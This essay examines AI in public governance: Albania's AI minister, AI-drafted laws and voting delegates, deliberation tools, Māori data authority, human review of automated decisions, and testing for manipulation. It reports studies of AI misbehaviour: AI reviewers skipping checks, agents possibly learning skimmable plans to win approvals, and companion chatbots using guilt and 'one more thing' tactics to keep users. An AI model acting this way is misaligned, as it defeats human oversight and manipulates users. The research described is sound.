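Those limits are useful, but the court did not test Diella against them. It found that it had no power to review the decrees on the grounds the opposition had chosen. As ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* points out, the ruling therefore did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down. A company that loses a tender after Diella processes the bids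 may have a better case, because it will have a specific decision to challenge.

### Laws drafted by AI

In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, asked ChatGPT to draft a law to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously. He waited until after the vote to reveal that a chatbot had written it, because he thought his colleagues might reject it if they knew.

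The councillors could read, amend or reject the bill, so in one sense they kept full control. But according to Rosário, ChatGPT had added ideas he had not asked for, including a 30-day deadline for replacing a meter and an exemption from water charges if the city missed it. These choices about public money may have been good, and a human aide might have suggested the same ones, but colleagues could have asked an aide why she chose 30 days.

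Using AI to draft laws could help small councils and opposition parties that cannot afford lawyers. It could also produce bills faster than anyone can study them. The United Arab Emirates announced in 2025 that it would use AI to suggest changes to its laws, and expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Some of the time would be saved on work that few people would miss, such as searching for conflicts with older laws. If the rest came from shortening consultation, people affected by a law would have less chance to object before it took effect.

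Albania also plans AI assistants for 83 members of parliament. According to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault, the assistants would record sessions, brief members on what they missed, support them with knowledge of EU law, and suggest responses during debates. The governing Socialists won 83 of the 140 seats, so the opposition may get none. Summaries of missed debates would be useful to any member, but if all members of the majority get their arguments from the same system, an error or slant in it could affect them all.

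A legislature can manage most of this by requiring a bill's sponsor to disclose substantial use of AI, and to identify and defend any provision that went beyond what the sponsor told the AI to write. In Porto Alegre, Rosário would have had to explain the deadline and the exemption before the vote. The rule would be hard to enforce against a sponsor who didn't disclose using AI, but a sponsor who cannot explain the bill is likely to have trouble in a debate anyway.

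### Delegates that vote for people

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies collective decisions, has proposed giving citizens software agents that learn their views and vote on their behalf. Such an agent could consider hundreds of bills that a busy person would never read. In a 2024 experiment, Hidalgo and two colleagues trained language models on Brazilians' choices among policies from the 2022 presidential candidates' programmes. The models predicted people's other choices better than one could by assuming that each person agreed with everything their preferred candidate proposed.

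That is a low standard for handing over a vote, because few people agree with a candidate about everything. The effect of errors may also depend on whose views are misread, not only on how many. Suppose 1,000 members of a housing cooperative vote through delegates, and 540 of them favour a proposal to build a nursery. If the delegates misread 10% of people on each side, the proposal gets 532 votes and still passes. If they misread 10% of the supporters and nobody else, it gets 486 and fails. The second case has fewer mistakes, 54 instead of 100, but produces the wrong result.

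When every delegate uses the same model, their errors could plausibly favour one side, since the model might treat concern about cost as opposition. An election authority could check for this by asking a random sample of members how they would have voted and comparing their answers with their delegates' votes.

Even if every prediction is right, delegates that vote for people can keep them from changing their minds. A person's view on the nursery may change when she hears a neighbour describe driving 40 minutes for childcare, but she never has that conversation if her delegate votes according to what she thought last year. A delegate that recommends a vote and explains it would give her more chance to reconsider than one that votes for her. For matters too minor to get most people's attention, such as the cooperative's choice of paint, a member could reasonably let her delegate vote, provided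 she can see each vote and change it before the count.

### Deliberation with an AI mediator

AI can also help people make decisions together. In October 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought political decisions should come from free and reasoned discussion.

People in small groups each wrote an opinion on a question of British politics. A language model drafted several statements that might express common ground, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined these predictions as if they were votes and showed the group the highest-ranked statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used those criticisms to write new drafts. The members then voted again on the result.

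The experiments involved more than 5,000 people in total. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave noticeable weight to dissenting criticisms rather than simply following the majority. An online citizens' assembly representative of the British population produced similar results.

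The human mediators were fellow participants, so the comparison is little evidence of how the system would do against a professional. The 56% preference is also modest. The members never spoke to each other, which is unusual for deliberation, so they could not question anyone about her experience or find out that they had misunderstood her. The system also did not check their facts, so a group that agreed on a clear statement based on a false claim would have counted as a success.

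Larger projects have since tried AI in real communities. In early 2025 Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county asked residents what they wanted from the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people took part on Polis, a website where users submit short ideas and vote on other people's. Software from Jigsaw, another part of Google, then sorted and summarised the results. More than half of the roughly 4,000 ideas had the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them.

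That is far more people than would come to a town meeting. But the participants volunteered, so they may not have been typical, and agreeing that the county needs more doctors is easier than agreeing to pay for them. The software also did less than the Habermas Machine. People wrote the ideas and voted on them, so anyone could compare the summary with the votes.

Both designs leave room for agenda control. A mediator that chooses which statements a group sees might leave out one that a minority would have defended well, and a specific demand, such as a wheelchair ramp at the courthouse, might be lost in a summary as "better public buildings". Organisers should let members add their own statements to the ballot, and should publish the strongest dissenting statement next to the agreed one. A council should also treat the result as advice, because the people who took part did not agree to bind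 those who didn't.

### Subsidiarity

Even a council that fully controls its software may be the wrong body to make a decision. Pope Leo XIV applies the principle of subsidiarity to AI in paragraphs 108 and 109 of *Magnifica humanitas*. This principle leaves decisions to the smallest community able to make them well. It has long been part of Catholic social teaching, and Pope Pius XI gave it a well-known formulation in 1931. It limits what larger bodies may take over but also obliges them to help smaller ones that cannot manage alone.

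Suppose a village school is considering an AI tutor. The teachers and parents know whether the children need help with reading, how much screen time is acceptable and which values they want a tutor to respect. They probably cannot tell whether the product leaks data or gives dangerous advice to a distressed child. Under subsidiarity, the education ministry would test tutors for safety and publish the results, and the school would decide whether to use one. The ministry would not require every school to buy the same tutor, since schools can make that decision themselves, or leave each school to do its own security testing without help.

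If decisions belong to the smallest community able to make them, a ministry that wants control can always claim that villages lack expertise, and a company can say the same about ministries. It would be fairer to ask first whether the smaller community could decide well with help, and to make the larger body show that the community could not. Some decisions need a larger body. If a company trains a model that could help someone attack power grids in 50 countries, the town that hosts its data centre cannot decide for everyone at risk, though it can still decide whether it has enough water to cool the servers.

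### Māori authority over AI

New Zealand's Human Rights Commission bases its approach to AI on Te Tiriti o Waitangi, the Māori text of the treaty that Māori chiefs and the British Crown signed in 1840. In that text, the chiefs granted the Crown *kāwanatanga*, or governorship, and kept *tino rangatiratanga*, or full authority, over their lands, villages and *taonga* (treasured things). The Crown also promised Māori the same rights as British subjects. In the English version, however, the chiefs gave up sovereignty.

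Many Māori regard their language, knowledge and data as taonga. On that view, a government that wants to train AI on Māori data needs the agreement of a partner with its own authority, and inviting comments on a finished plan is not enough. The separate promise of equal rights would give Māori grounds to object to a benefits system that wrongly refused them more often than other people, whoever owned the data.

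The Māori claim to authority under Te Tiriti is stronger than a claim based on subsidiarity. Under subsidiarity, a small community has authority because it can decide well, so a larger body might take over by showing that the community was failing. Māori authority does not depend on ability, because it existed before the state did and Māori did not give it up in the Māori text of the treaty.

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is an example of a community using this authority. In 2018 it asked Māori speakers to record phrases for speech recognition software and collected more than 300 hours of speech in about ten days. It then built its own tools and declined to hand the recordings to foreign technology companies. Under its licence, the organisation acts as a guardian of the data and allows uses that benefit Māori. The drawback of keeping control is that a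 large company might have produced better tools sooner, which might have helped people learning the language. Te Hiku's supporters can reply that the company would have decided what the tools were for and how much to charge for them.

### Who may consent for a community

Suppose a company wants to train a voice assistant on an archive of elders speaking a tribal dialect. The tribal council might agree, while the clan whose elders made the recordings refuses. Most of the tribe's members may live in distant cities and have no vote in either body. If the company can choose whom to ask, it will be tempted to pick whoever is likely to agree.

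The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples calls on states to consult Indigenous peoples through their own representative institutions and obtain their free, prior and informed consent before adopting measures that may affect them. The community should therefore choose the body that will represent it, preferably before any company makes an offer, and say what that body may agree to. Members in the cities need a way to vote on large agreements. Consent should cover a particular use for a limited time, so that a company allowed to build a dictionary can't use the same permission to build a telemarketing system.

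Withdrawing consent is difficult once a company has trained a model, because deleting the recordings does not remove what the model learned from them. The agreement should specify whether the company must retire the model if the tribe withdraws consent. Without such a clause, the tribe could only withhold future recordings.

Respecting a community's authority can also leave some of its members unprotected. Julia Martinez challenged a rule of her tribe, the Santa Clara Pueblo, that excluded from membership the children of women who married outside the tribe but accepted the children of men who did. In 1978 the US Supreme Court held that she could not challenge the rule in federal court. Supporters of the decision say that a people does not govern itself if outsiders decide who its members are. Critics reply that Martinez needed protection from the tribe's authority.

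For AI, some of this conflict is avoidable. The tribe can give each family a veto over its own material, because a family that withholds its grandmother's recordings from the company does little harm to anyone else. Members should also be able to see the proposed agreement, publish their objections and refuse to use the finished assistant without losing access to tribal services. Outside courts could then concentrate on serious violations of basic rights and leave the tribe to decide about its language.

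Withholding one voice only partly satisfies a dissenting family, because the assistant will still speak the family's dialect. An individual veto could prevent that only by letting one household decide for the whole tribe. The tribe could instead make the project easier to stop than to start, for example by requiring two-thirds of voting members to approve the agreement and a simple majority to renew it every three years. If the assistant had begun to replace conversations with elders by the time of a renewal vote, the objectors could present that to the others as new evidence.

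## Making human review effective

European law requires a human to decide whether a platform suspends a courier, Canada's federal departments must leave their most serious decisions to people, and Albania's government has promised that a human commission will make the final decision on tenders. These rules don't protect anyone if the human simply approves whatever the software recommends.

Doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, seem to have done this. According to internal documents seen by ProPublica, software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of tests and treatments that the company accepted for it. Company doctors then signed the refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. In two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At five minutes per claim, the work would have taken 25,000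 hours instead of about 100.

Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, received one of these refusals for a $350 blood test. The test had confirmed the vitamin D deficiency his own doctor suspected, but another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer finally read his file and decided the test had been necessary. Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. It also denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them.

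### Why a signature can be empty

Cigna's doctors had too little time to review claims, but more time alone would not have been enough. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's gender. Reviewers who see only a summary can't verify it beyond checking that it is consistent.

Reviewers also need the authority to change a decision, without being punished for using it. A caseworker lacks that authority if she can send a claim back to the same software but can't award the benefit herself. Cigna sent its medical directors monthly scorecards of how many claims they had handled. Its dashboards listed four minutes per case for requests to approve treatment in advance, according to ProPublica reporting republished by PNHP, a doctors' campaign group. Debby Day, a medical director who took longer over her cases, said the company threatened to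 fire her.

Even mild pressure to agree with the software can weaken human review. In the World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), the technology executive Tony Bader writes that oversight becomes "ceremonial" if managers must defend every departure from the software's advice. A busy reviewer will tend to agree when agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a page of reasons. An agency could ask for a sentence of reasons whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

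Deference to the machine is the hardest cause to remove, because it affects even competent reviewers with the whole file and plenty of time. Psychologists call it automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* explains that a reviewer may follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or overlook a problem because the software did not raise it. People also defer more when an answer is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

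*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to win the radiologists' trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Hospitals would be unlikely to use a tool that was wrong so often, so the figures are a poor guide to how often deference causes mistakes in practice. But they are good evidence that experience only partly protects against deferring to wrong suggestions.

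### Two conditions for meaningful human control

People have meaningful human control over a system when it responds to relevant human reasons and an identifiable person understands the system and can answer for the outcome. The term comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven later adapted the two conditions from a theory of moral responsibility.

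The tracking condition requires a system to respond to reasons. A benefits system meets it if a good reason to pay the claimant, such as a new medical report, would change the system's decision. If staff cannot add the report to the file, the system fails the condition no matter who signs the decision letter.

The condition about responsibility is called tracing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it as being able to trace the system's behaviour to a human who understood it and could influence it. At the benefits agency, that person might be an official who knows how the software weighs old medical evidence against new, and who could have had it changed.

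Cigna's list responded to the company's wish to save money, but not to a doctor's reason for testing a patient with bone pain. The definition doesn't settle which reasons are relevant, so somebody has to decide. The doctors who signed the letters were easy to identify, yet they knew almost nothing about the cases. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team designed the system, was in a better position to answer for it.

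Governments and scholars still disagree about how to apply the term, and the United States has criticised it as subjective. A well-designed system with a responsible official could meet both conditions without anyone reviewing or signing off on each decision. An auditor can learn a lot by asking which new fact would change a particular decision, and who could explain why.

### What Article 14 requires

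Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

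None of these duties applies yet, because the European Union postponed Article 14 in 2026, along with other rules on high-risk systems. It takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes.

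The duty about over-reliance is weak, because a reviewer can be aware of automation bias and still defer to the machine. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm that reviewers have been trained and that there is a stop button, or could run an empirical test by watching reviewers work and counting how many bad outputs they catch.

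Checklists are cheap, but a company could meet every item on one even if its doctors spend only 1.2 seconds on each claim. Testing needs specialists and is expensive, and tests may not carry over from one office to another. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first and testing when its results are unclear. For decisions about someone's income or liberty, testing seems worth the money even when the checklist shows no problems.

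### What the trials have found

In 2022 Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, examined 41 policies that required people to oversee those algorithms. He concluded that people were mostly unable to provide the required oversight, and that the policies made faulty algorithms look legitimate. He wanted agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works and get public approval before adopting an algorithm.

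Two years later, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. This complicates oversight policies, because an agency may appoint a reviewer while its software is poor and keep her after the software becomes more accurate than she is.

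Lawmakers often expect human reviewers to catch discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one, and they followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. They often disagreed with the AI, but their disagreement did not filter out the bias. The fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025). An employer would do better to fix its model than to rely on recruiters to notice its flaws.

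Medical trials have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. A 2026 trial gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Both approaches improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but again the doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

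In a pathology experiment reported in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts made their own estimate before seeing the AI's. In 67 of 560 assessments, they then switched to the AI's answer on whether a sample was above or below a threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38. Time pressure didn't make the harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The experiment was too small for firm conclusions.

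A trial in lung pathology was more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations and rose more often. When the software is good, deferring to it does little harm, though the reviewer also contributes less.

Explaining an AI's output has helped human reviewers less than hoped. *From model failure to system harm* describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI reduced diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not significantly help. In The Parliament Magazine, researchers who want the AI Act to mandate oversight tests report that participants in their own experiment did not learn to disregard poor advice, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several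 rounds of practice with it.

Evidence from courts suggests that a reviewer is more likely to add something if she knows relevant facts that the software does not, for example because she has met the claimant. Judges often override risk scores, and *Man and Machine* cites a study in which some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently by using information it lacked. But prejudice can also lead to overrides. In another study cited there, a defendant's race, age, employment and marital status all helped predict whether a judge would depart from the algorithm's advice.

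Most of this research used artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their actual jobs. An agency should therefore test its own reviewers, since the trials cannot show how good those reviewers are.

### Agents that tire their overseers

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before a person sees a result. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that supervising such a system "degrades the overseer".

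When an agent keeps asking for permission, its user develops approval fatigue and stops reading what she approves. If the agent rarely fails, she also loses track of what it is doing and may lose the skill to take over, which leaves her ill prepared for the rare case where she must intervene. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat quick approvals as success and train on them, agents could learn to produce confident, simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even rarer.

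The proposed changes cover both the software and the job. In a housing office, a caseworker might write down what she thinks should happen to a tenancy before she sees the AI agent's plan. The agent would pause before any consequential change, and would show related changes together so that she could judge them as a whole. Ordinary software would check dates and sums. Her manager would give her breaks, rotate her between tasks, have her do some cases without AI, and drop any target that rewarded her for approving more. People who benefited from an approval would not be allowed to give it.

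One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as it goes. This reply is good for long, complicated tasks but weaker for an agent that only books meeting rooms. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but a tired reviewer may not read them.

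The paper argues for a position and does not test the remedies together. It describes a risk that agents will learn from careless approvals, but nobody has yet measured that risk. The remedies can also work against each other, because every extra pause gives the caseworker one more thing to approve. An office should therefore keep pauses for actions that would be hard to undo.

Replacing a tired human reviewer with an AI would not necessarily help. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial briefs drafted by AI and could look up the true figures. When the error rate was 2%, three in four AI reviewers checked nothing. The result does not apply directly to people, but it is a reason to test AI reviewers as thoroughly as human ones.

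### Counting minutes and mistakes

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to decide 10,000 claims a month and has two reviewers, each with 7,200 minutes a month to check the decisions. They have 1.44 minutes per claim. If a proper review takes ten minutes, reviewing every claim takes 100,000 minutes a month, which requires about 14 reviewers.

If an agency can't afford 14 reviewers and has two skim everything instead, they might create more errors than they fix, which is the problem Huq warned about. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. If the reviewers correct 30% of these but wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct decisions, they fix 150 errors and create 190, so the total rises to 540.

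| Reviewers' performance | Errors before review | Corrected | Created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 30% of errors, reverse 2% of correct decisions | 500 | 150 | 190 | 540 |
| Correct 38%, reverse 2% | 500 | 190 | 190 | 500 |
| Correct 30%, reverse 2%, with better software | 200 | 60 | 196 | 336 |
| Review only refusals: correct 80%, reverse 2% | 500 | 240 | 23 | 283 |

Wrongly reversing 2% of correct decisions does a lot of damage because there are 19 correct decisions for every wrong one. The reviewers would have to catch 38% of the errors just to fix as many decisions as they spoil. When the software improves and only 200 decisions are wrong, the same reviewers do even more harm, because they have fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to spoil.

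The last row of the table shows what two reviewers could do with a better plan. Suppose the software approves 8,560 claims and proposes refusing 1,440, and 300 of those refusals are wrong. The reviewers now have ten minutes for each refusal. If that lets them correct 80% of the wrongful refusals, errors fall to 283, even though nobody checks the 200 wrongful approvals.

The choice of cases to review can therefore matter as much as the skill of the reviewers. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes the same point about public services. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates a similar choice for SNAP, the US food assistance programme. If reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors that AI flagged, 17 jurisdictions would reach the target for payment errors by reviewing flagged cases alone. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors that the AI missed, would raise the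 number to 24.

Error totals also count every mistake equally. If the 150 corrected errors were all wrongful refusals, and the 190 new ones were all payments to people who did not qualify, the first review in the table would still be worthwhile for anyone who thought a wrongful refusal more than about 1.3 times as bad as a wrongful payment. The agency should state its own ratio openly before it sees the results.

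### Tests an auditor can run

An auditor can estimate how many errors reviewers catch by planting files with known mistakes among the real ones. If the reviewers catch 30 out of 50, their true rate is probably between 46% and 72%. She should plant correct files too, since reviewers who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. If reviewers wrongly reject 2% of correct files, she would expect to see only one such error in 50, so measuring that rate takes several hundred correct files.

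Planted errors give misleading results if they are easier to spot than real ones, or so common that reviewers become unusually alert. Reviewers may also learn to recognise them. The auditor should copy mistakes the software has made, keep them rare, and withdraw each file before it affects a payment. Planted errors can also be used for training, and *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends giving clinicians deliberately wrong AI advice in simulations.

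Override rates take less work to collect, since most systems already record them, but they are easy to misread. The reviewers who raised errors from 500 to 540 overturned 340 decisions, or 3.4%. Another team could overturn the same number but be right about 300 of them, which would cut errors from 500 to 240. A rate near zero might mean that the software is excellent or that reviewers aren't reading the files. The auditor should have experts re-examine a sample of overrides and a sample of approvals, without telling them which are which. She can also check whether overrides become rarer towards the end of a shift even though the cases are no easier.

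In a blind first judgement, the reviewer records her own decision before she sees the software's. The auditor can then see how often she changes her mind and whether the change is an improvement, as in the pathology experiment. This is the most direct test of deference. It fails if the file contains a summary written by the same software, because her judgement is then not blind. She may also enter a careless guess, knowing that the software's answer will follow. She and the software may also agree and both be wrong, so the auditor still needs an independent way to establish the correct answer. Since a blind judgement takes as long as deciding the case from scratch, an agency can usually do this only for a random sample of cases.

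Time records can prove that a review did not happen, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. A longer time does not prove that a review took place, because a reviewer may leave a file open without reading it. An average of 1.44 minutes per claim could mean that she spends ten minutes on a tenth of the claims and 29 seconds on each of the rest, which might be sensible if she picks the right tenth. It is more worrying if she spends no longer on complicated cases than on simple ones.

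Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring of this kind is workplace surveillance, and that reviewers will adapt to whatever their managers measure. If managers reward a high override rate, reviewers will override more decisions, including some they shouldn't. An agency can reduce both problems by giving individual records to the auditor and only team totals to managers. It can also respond to poor results by changing caseloads or training before it blames anyone.

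### When to replace human review

When test results are poor, the first step is to improve the review by cutting caseloads, giving reviewers the full file or sending them different cases. Someone must also be able to act on a fault that affects many people. In a hiring example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a transcription tool makes more errors for certain applicants. A recruiter can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess an applicant herself, while separate teams watch for patterns and can stop the evaluation software.

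If review still does more harm than good, full automation is the best choice for decisions with small effects that are easy to reverse, such as paying a claim that plainly meets every condition. The agency can spend the money it saves on checking samples of the decisions, and a named official should still answer for the system. To fully automate a decision with serious effects, the agency would also need a legal basis under Article 22 of the GDPR.

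Appeals suit decisions that people can understand, challenge and have corrected without lasting harm. If 5% of 10,000 claimants appealed, two reviewers would have almost 29 minutes for each case, and the claimant could tell them what the software had missed. But decisions that nobody appeals may still be wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal refusals made by its system, and Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reported that about 80% of the refusals customers appealed were overturned. Those who appealed probably had stronger cases than average, but many of the others might well have won too. An agency that relies on appeals should therefore reopen a random sample of undisputed refusals.

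A ban is appropriate when a mistake would be grave or permanent and reviewers cannot reliably catch it. It is also appropriate when the person affected is owed a human judge but the reviewer in practice only confirms the software's answer. An appeal would come too late for a tenant who has already lost her home, and a rejected job applicant can rarely see that a tool treats people like her worse than others. In such cases the agency or employer should remove the software's recommendation and have people decide from the evidence. This will cost more and take longer, and an agency with only two reviewers for 10,000 such decisions will have to hire more before it can make them properly.

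## Testing for manipulation

Human review can correct a system's bad decision, but it does little for someone whom a system has talked into making a bad decision, because her choice will look free in the records. To find out whether a system manipulates its users, an auditor has to compare what people choose with and without it. The auditor also has to decide what counts as manipulation, which philosophers disagree about.

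### Five ways to influence a borrower

Suppose a woman asks the assistant on a price comparison site how to borrow €5,000 for a new boiler. Her bank charges 9% over three years, or €159 a month and €5,724 in total. Another lender charges 14% over five years, or €116 a month and about €6,980 in total. The second lender pays the site a commission, so the site's owner would like her to choose the more expensive loan.

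Rational persuasion means giving the borrower reasons she can check. The assistant could point out that the monthly payments on the more expensive loan are €43 lower, which matters if she can't afford more than €120 a month. That would be good advice, provided the assistant also mentioned that the loan costs €1,256 more in total.

A nudge changes how options appear without removing any of them, as when a loan site puts the more expensive loan at the top of the list. Deception means causing a false belief, such as that the more expensive loan is the cheapest overall. Coercion restricts a person's options by force or threat, as when the site threatens to tell a borrower's landlord about a missed payment unless she signs.

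Manipulation influences a person by bypassing their judgement or exploiting weaknesses in it, rather than by giving reasons. For example, an assistant might notice that a user is ashamed of needing money and mention this whenever she hesitates to sign an agreement, until signing comes as a relief. This would be manipulation even if everything the assistant said were true and she could still refuse.

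These categories overlap. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) treats deception as a special case of manipulation. Nudges are harder to classify because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), there is no consensus about which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative. Defenders of nudges point out that something has to come first on any list. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, passengers in a crowded subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out the door. Similarly, the site has to put one loan first, but it doesn't have to choose the one that pays commission.

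### Three definitions and their problem cases

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The definition covers a list that a website has secretly ordered by commission, but it doesn't cover a guilt trip, which seems manipulative even though the person being guilt-tripped usually notices it.

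Another account defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. If this means that reasoning plays no part at all, hardly anything qualifies, because even the ashamed borrower is still comparing loans. If it means any influence other than argument, it covers too much, including graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking and dressing smartly for a job interview.

The philosopher Joel Rudinow proposed in 1978 that people manipulate by deceiving someone or by playing on a supposed weakness. His definition fits guilt trips well, but a surgeon's choice of words is harder to classify. Some evidence suggests that patients accept an operation more readily when told that 90% survive than when told that 10% die. A surgeon who uses the first wording to steer a patient towards an operation he needs is exploiting a weakness in his judgement, yet she has told him the truth and may have saved his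 life.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* concludes that counterexamples have severely weakened the accounts of manipulation as hidden influence or as bypassing reason, and that the popular alternative, which treats it as trickery, fails too. An auditor can still test for manipulation without a perfect definition by listing the tactics she objects to and looking for them. In doubtful cases such as the surgeon's, she can ask people whether they still accept the influence once they understand it.

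### The AI Act's two bans on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two bans on manipulation, which apply both to companies that supply AI systems and to organisations that use them. Under the ban on manipulative techniques, a regulator would have to establish four things.

| Element | What the law requires | How it might apply to the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The assistant keeps returning to the borrower's shame |
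| Distortion | This appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision | She stops comparing total costs |
| Decision | She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made | She would have borrowed from her bank |
| Harm | The decision causes significant harm to her or others, or is reasonably likely to | She pays an extra €1,256 over five years |

The other ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The system must materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it doesn't have to use a manipulative technique. An assistant that targeted people behind on their rent might fall under the ban.

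The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban on manipulative techniques applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. That matters because an assistant trained to sell loans might learn to shame people even if the company never told it to.

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that a test for manipulation should cover more than significant harm. Small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society, even though a court might not consider any one of them significant. They also think that trying to subvert someone's reasoning wrongs that person even if the attempt fails. And before a company releases a system, testers can observe how it behaves but not the harm it will do.

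The law is also vague. It does not define "manipulative", and a company cannot easily tell when an impairment becomes "appreciable" or how a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative without anyone intending it. The European Commission issued guidelines in February 2025, but they were not binding at the time, as Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* notes. Supporters of the wording can argue that a precise list of tactics would be easy to evade, and that without the requirement of significant harm the ban might cover a lot of ordinary advertising. Those are fair reasons to keep the legal threshold high, but they do not justify a developer's decision to stop testing once it is confident that it can stay below that threshold.

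### Experiments that show manipulation

Companion apps provide some of the clearest evidence of manipulation. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used GPT-4o to simulate users of six popular apps, each of whom said goodbye after four exchanges. They checked 200 replies from each app for tactics such as guilt, pleading and hints of something the user would miss. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one tactic, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellbeing app called Flourish, used none, and including it lowers the average to about 31%.

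To measure the effect on real people, the researchers had 1,161 adults talk to a purpose-built chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies at random. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 further messages. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 further messages. The other four tactics, which included "I exist solely for you", also kept people longer than the ordinary farewell did.

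This was manipulation because the users had said they were leaving, and the chatbot gave them no good reason to stay. Curiosity and anger helped explain the extra engagement, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of users who kept writing, 75% repeated that they wanted to leave. The measured harm was about 80 seconds of a user's time, which is far below significant harm under the AI Act.

A later experiment suggests that companies cannot rely on complaints to detect the problem. The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" reply, was among the least likely to drive customers away. People who read it recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it.

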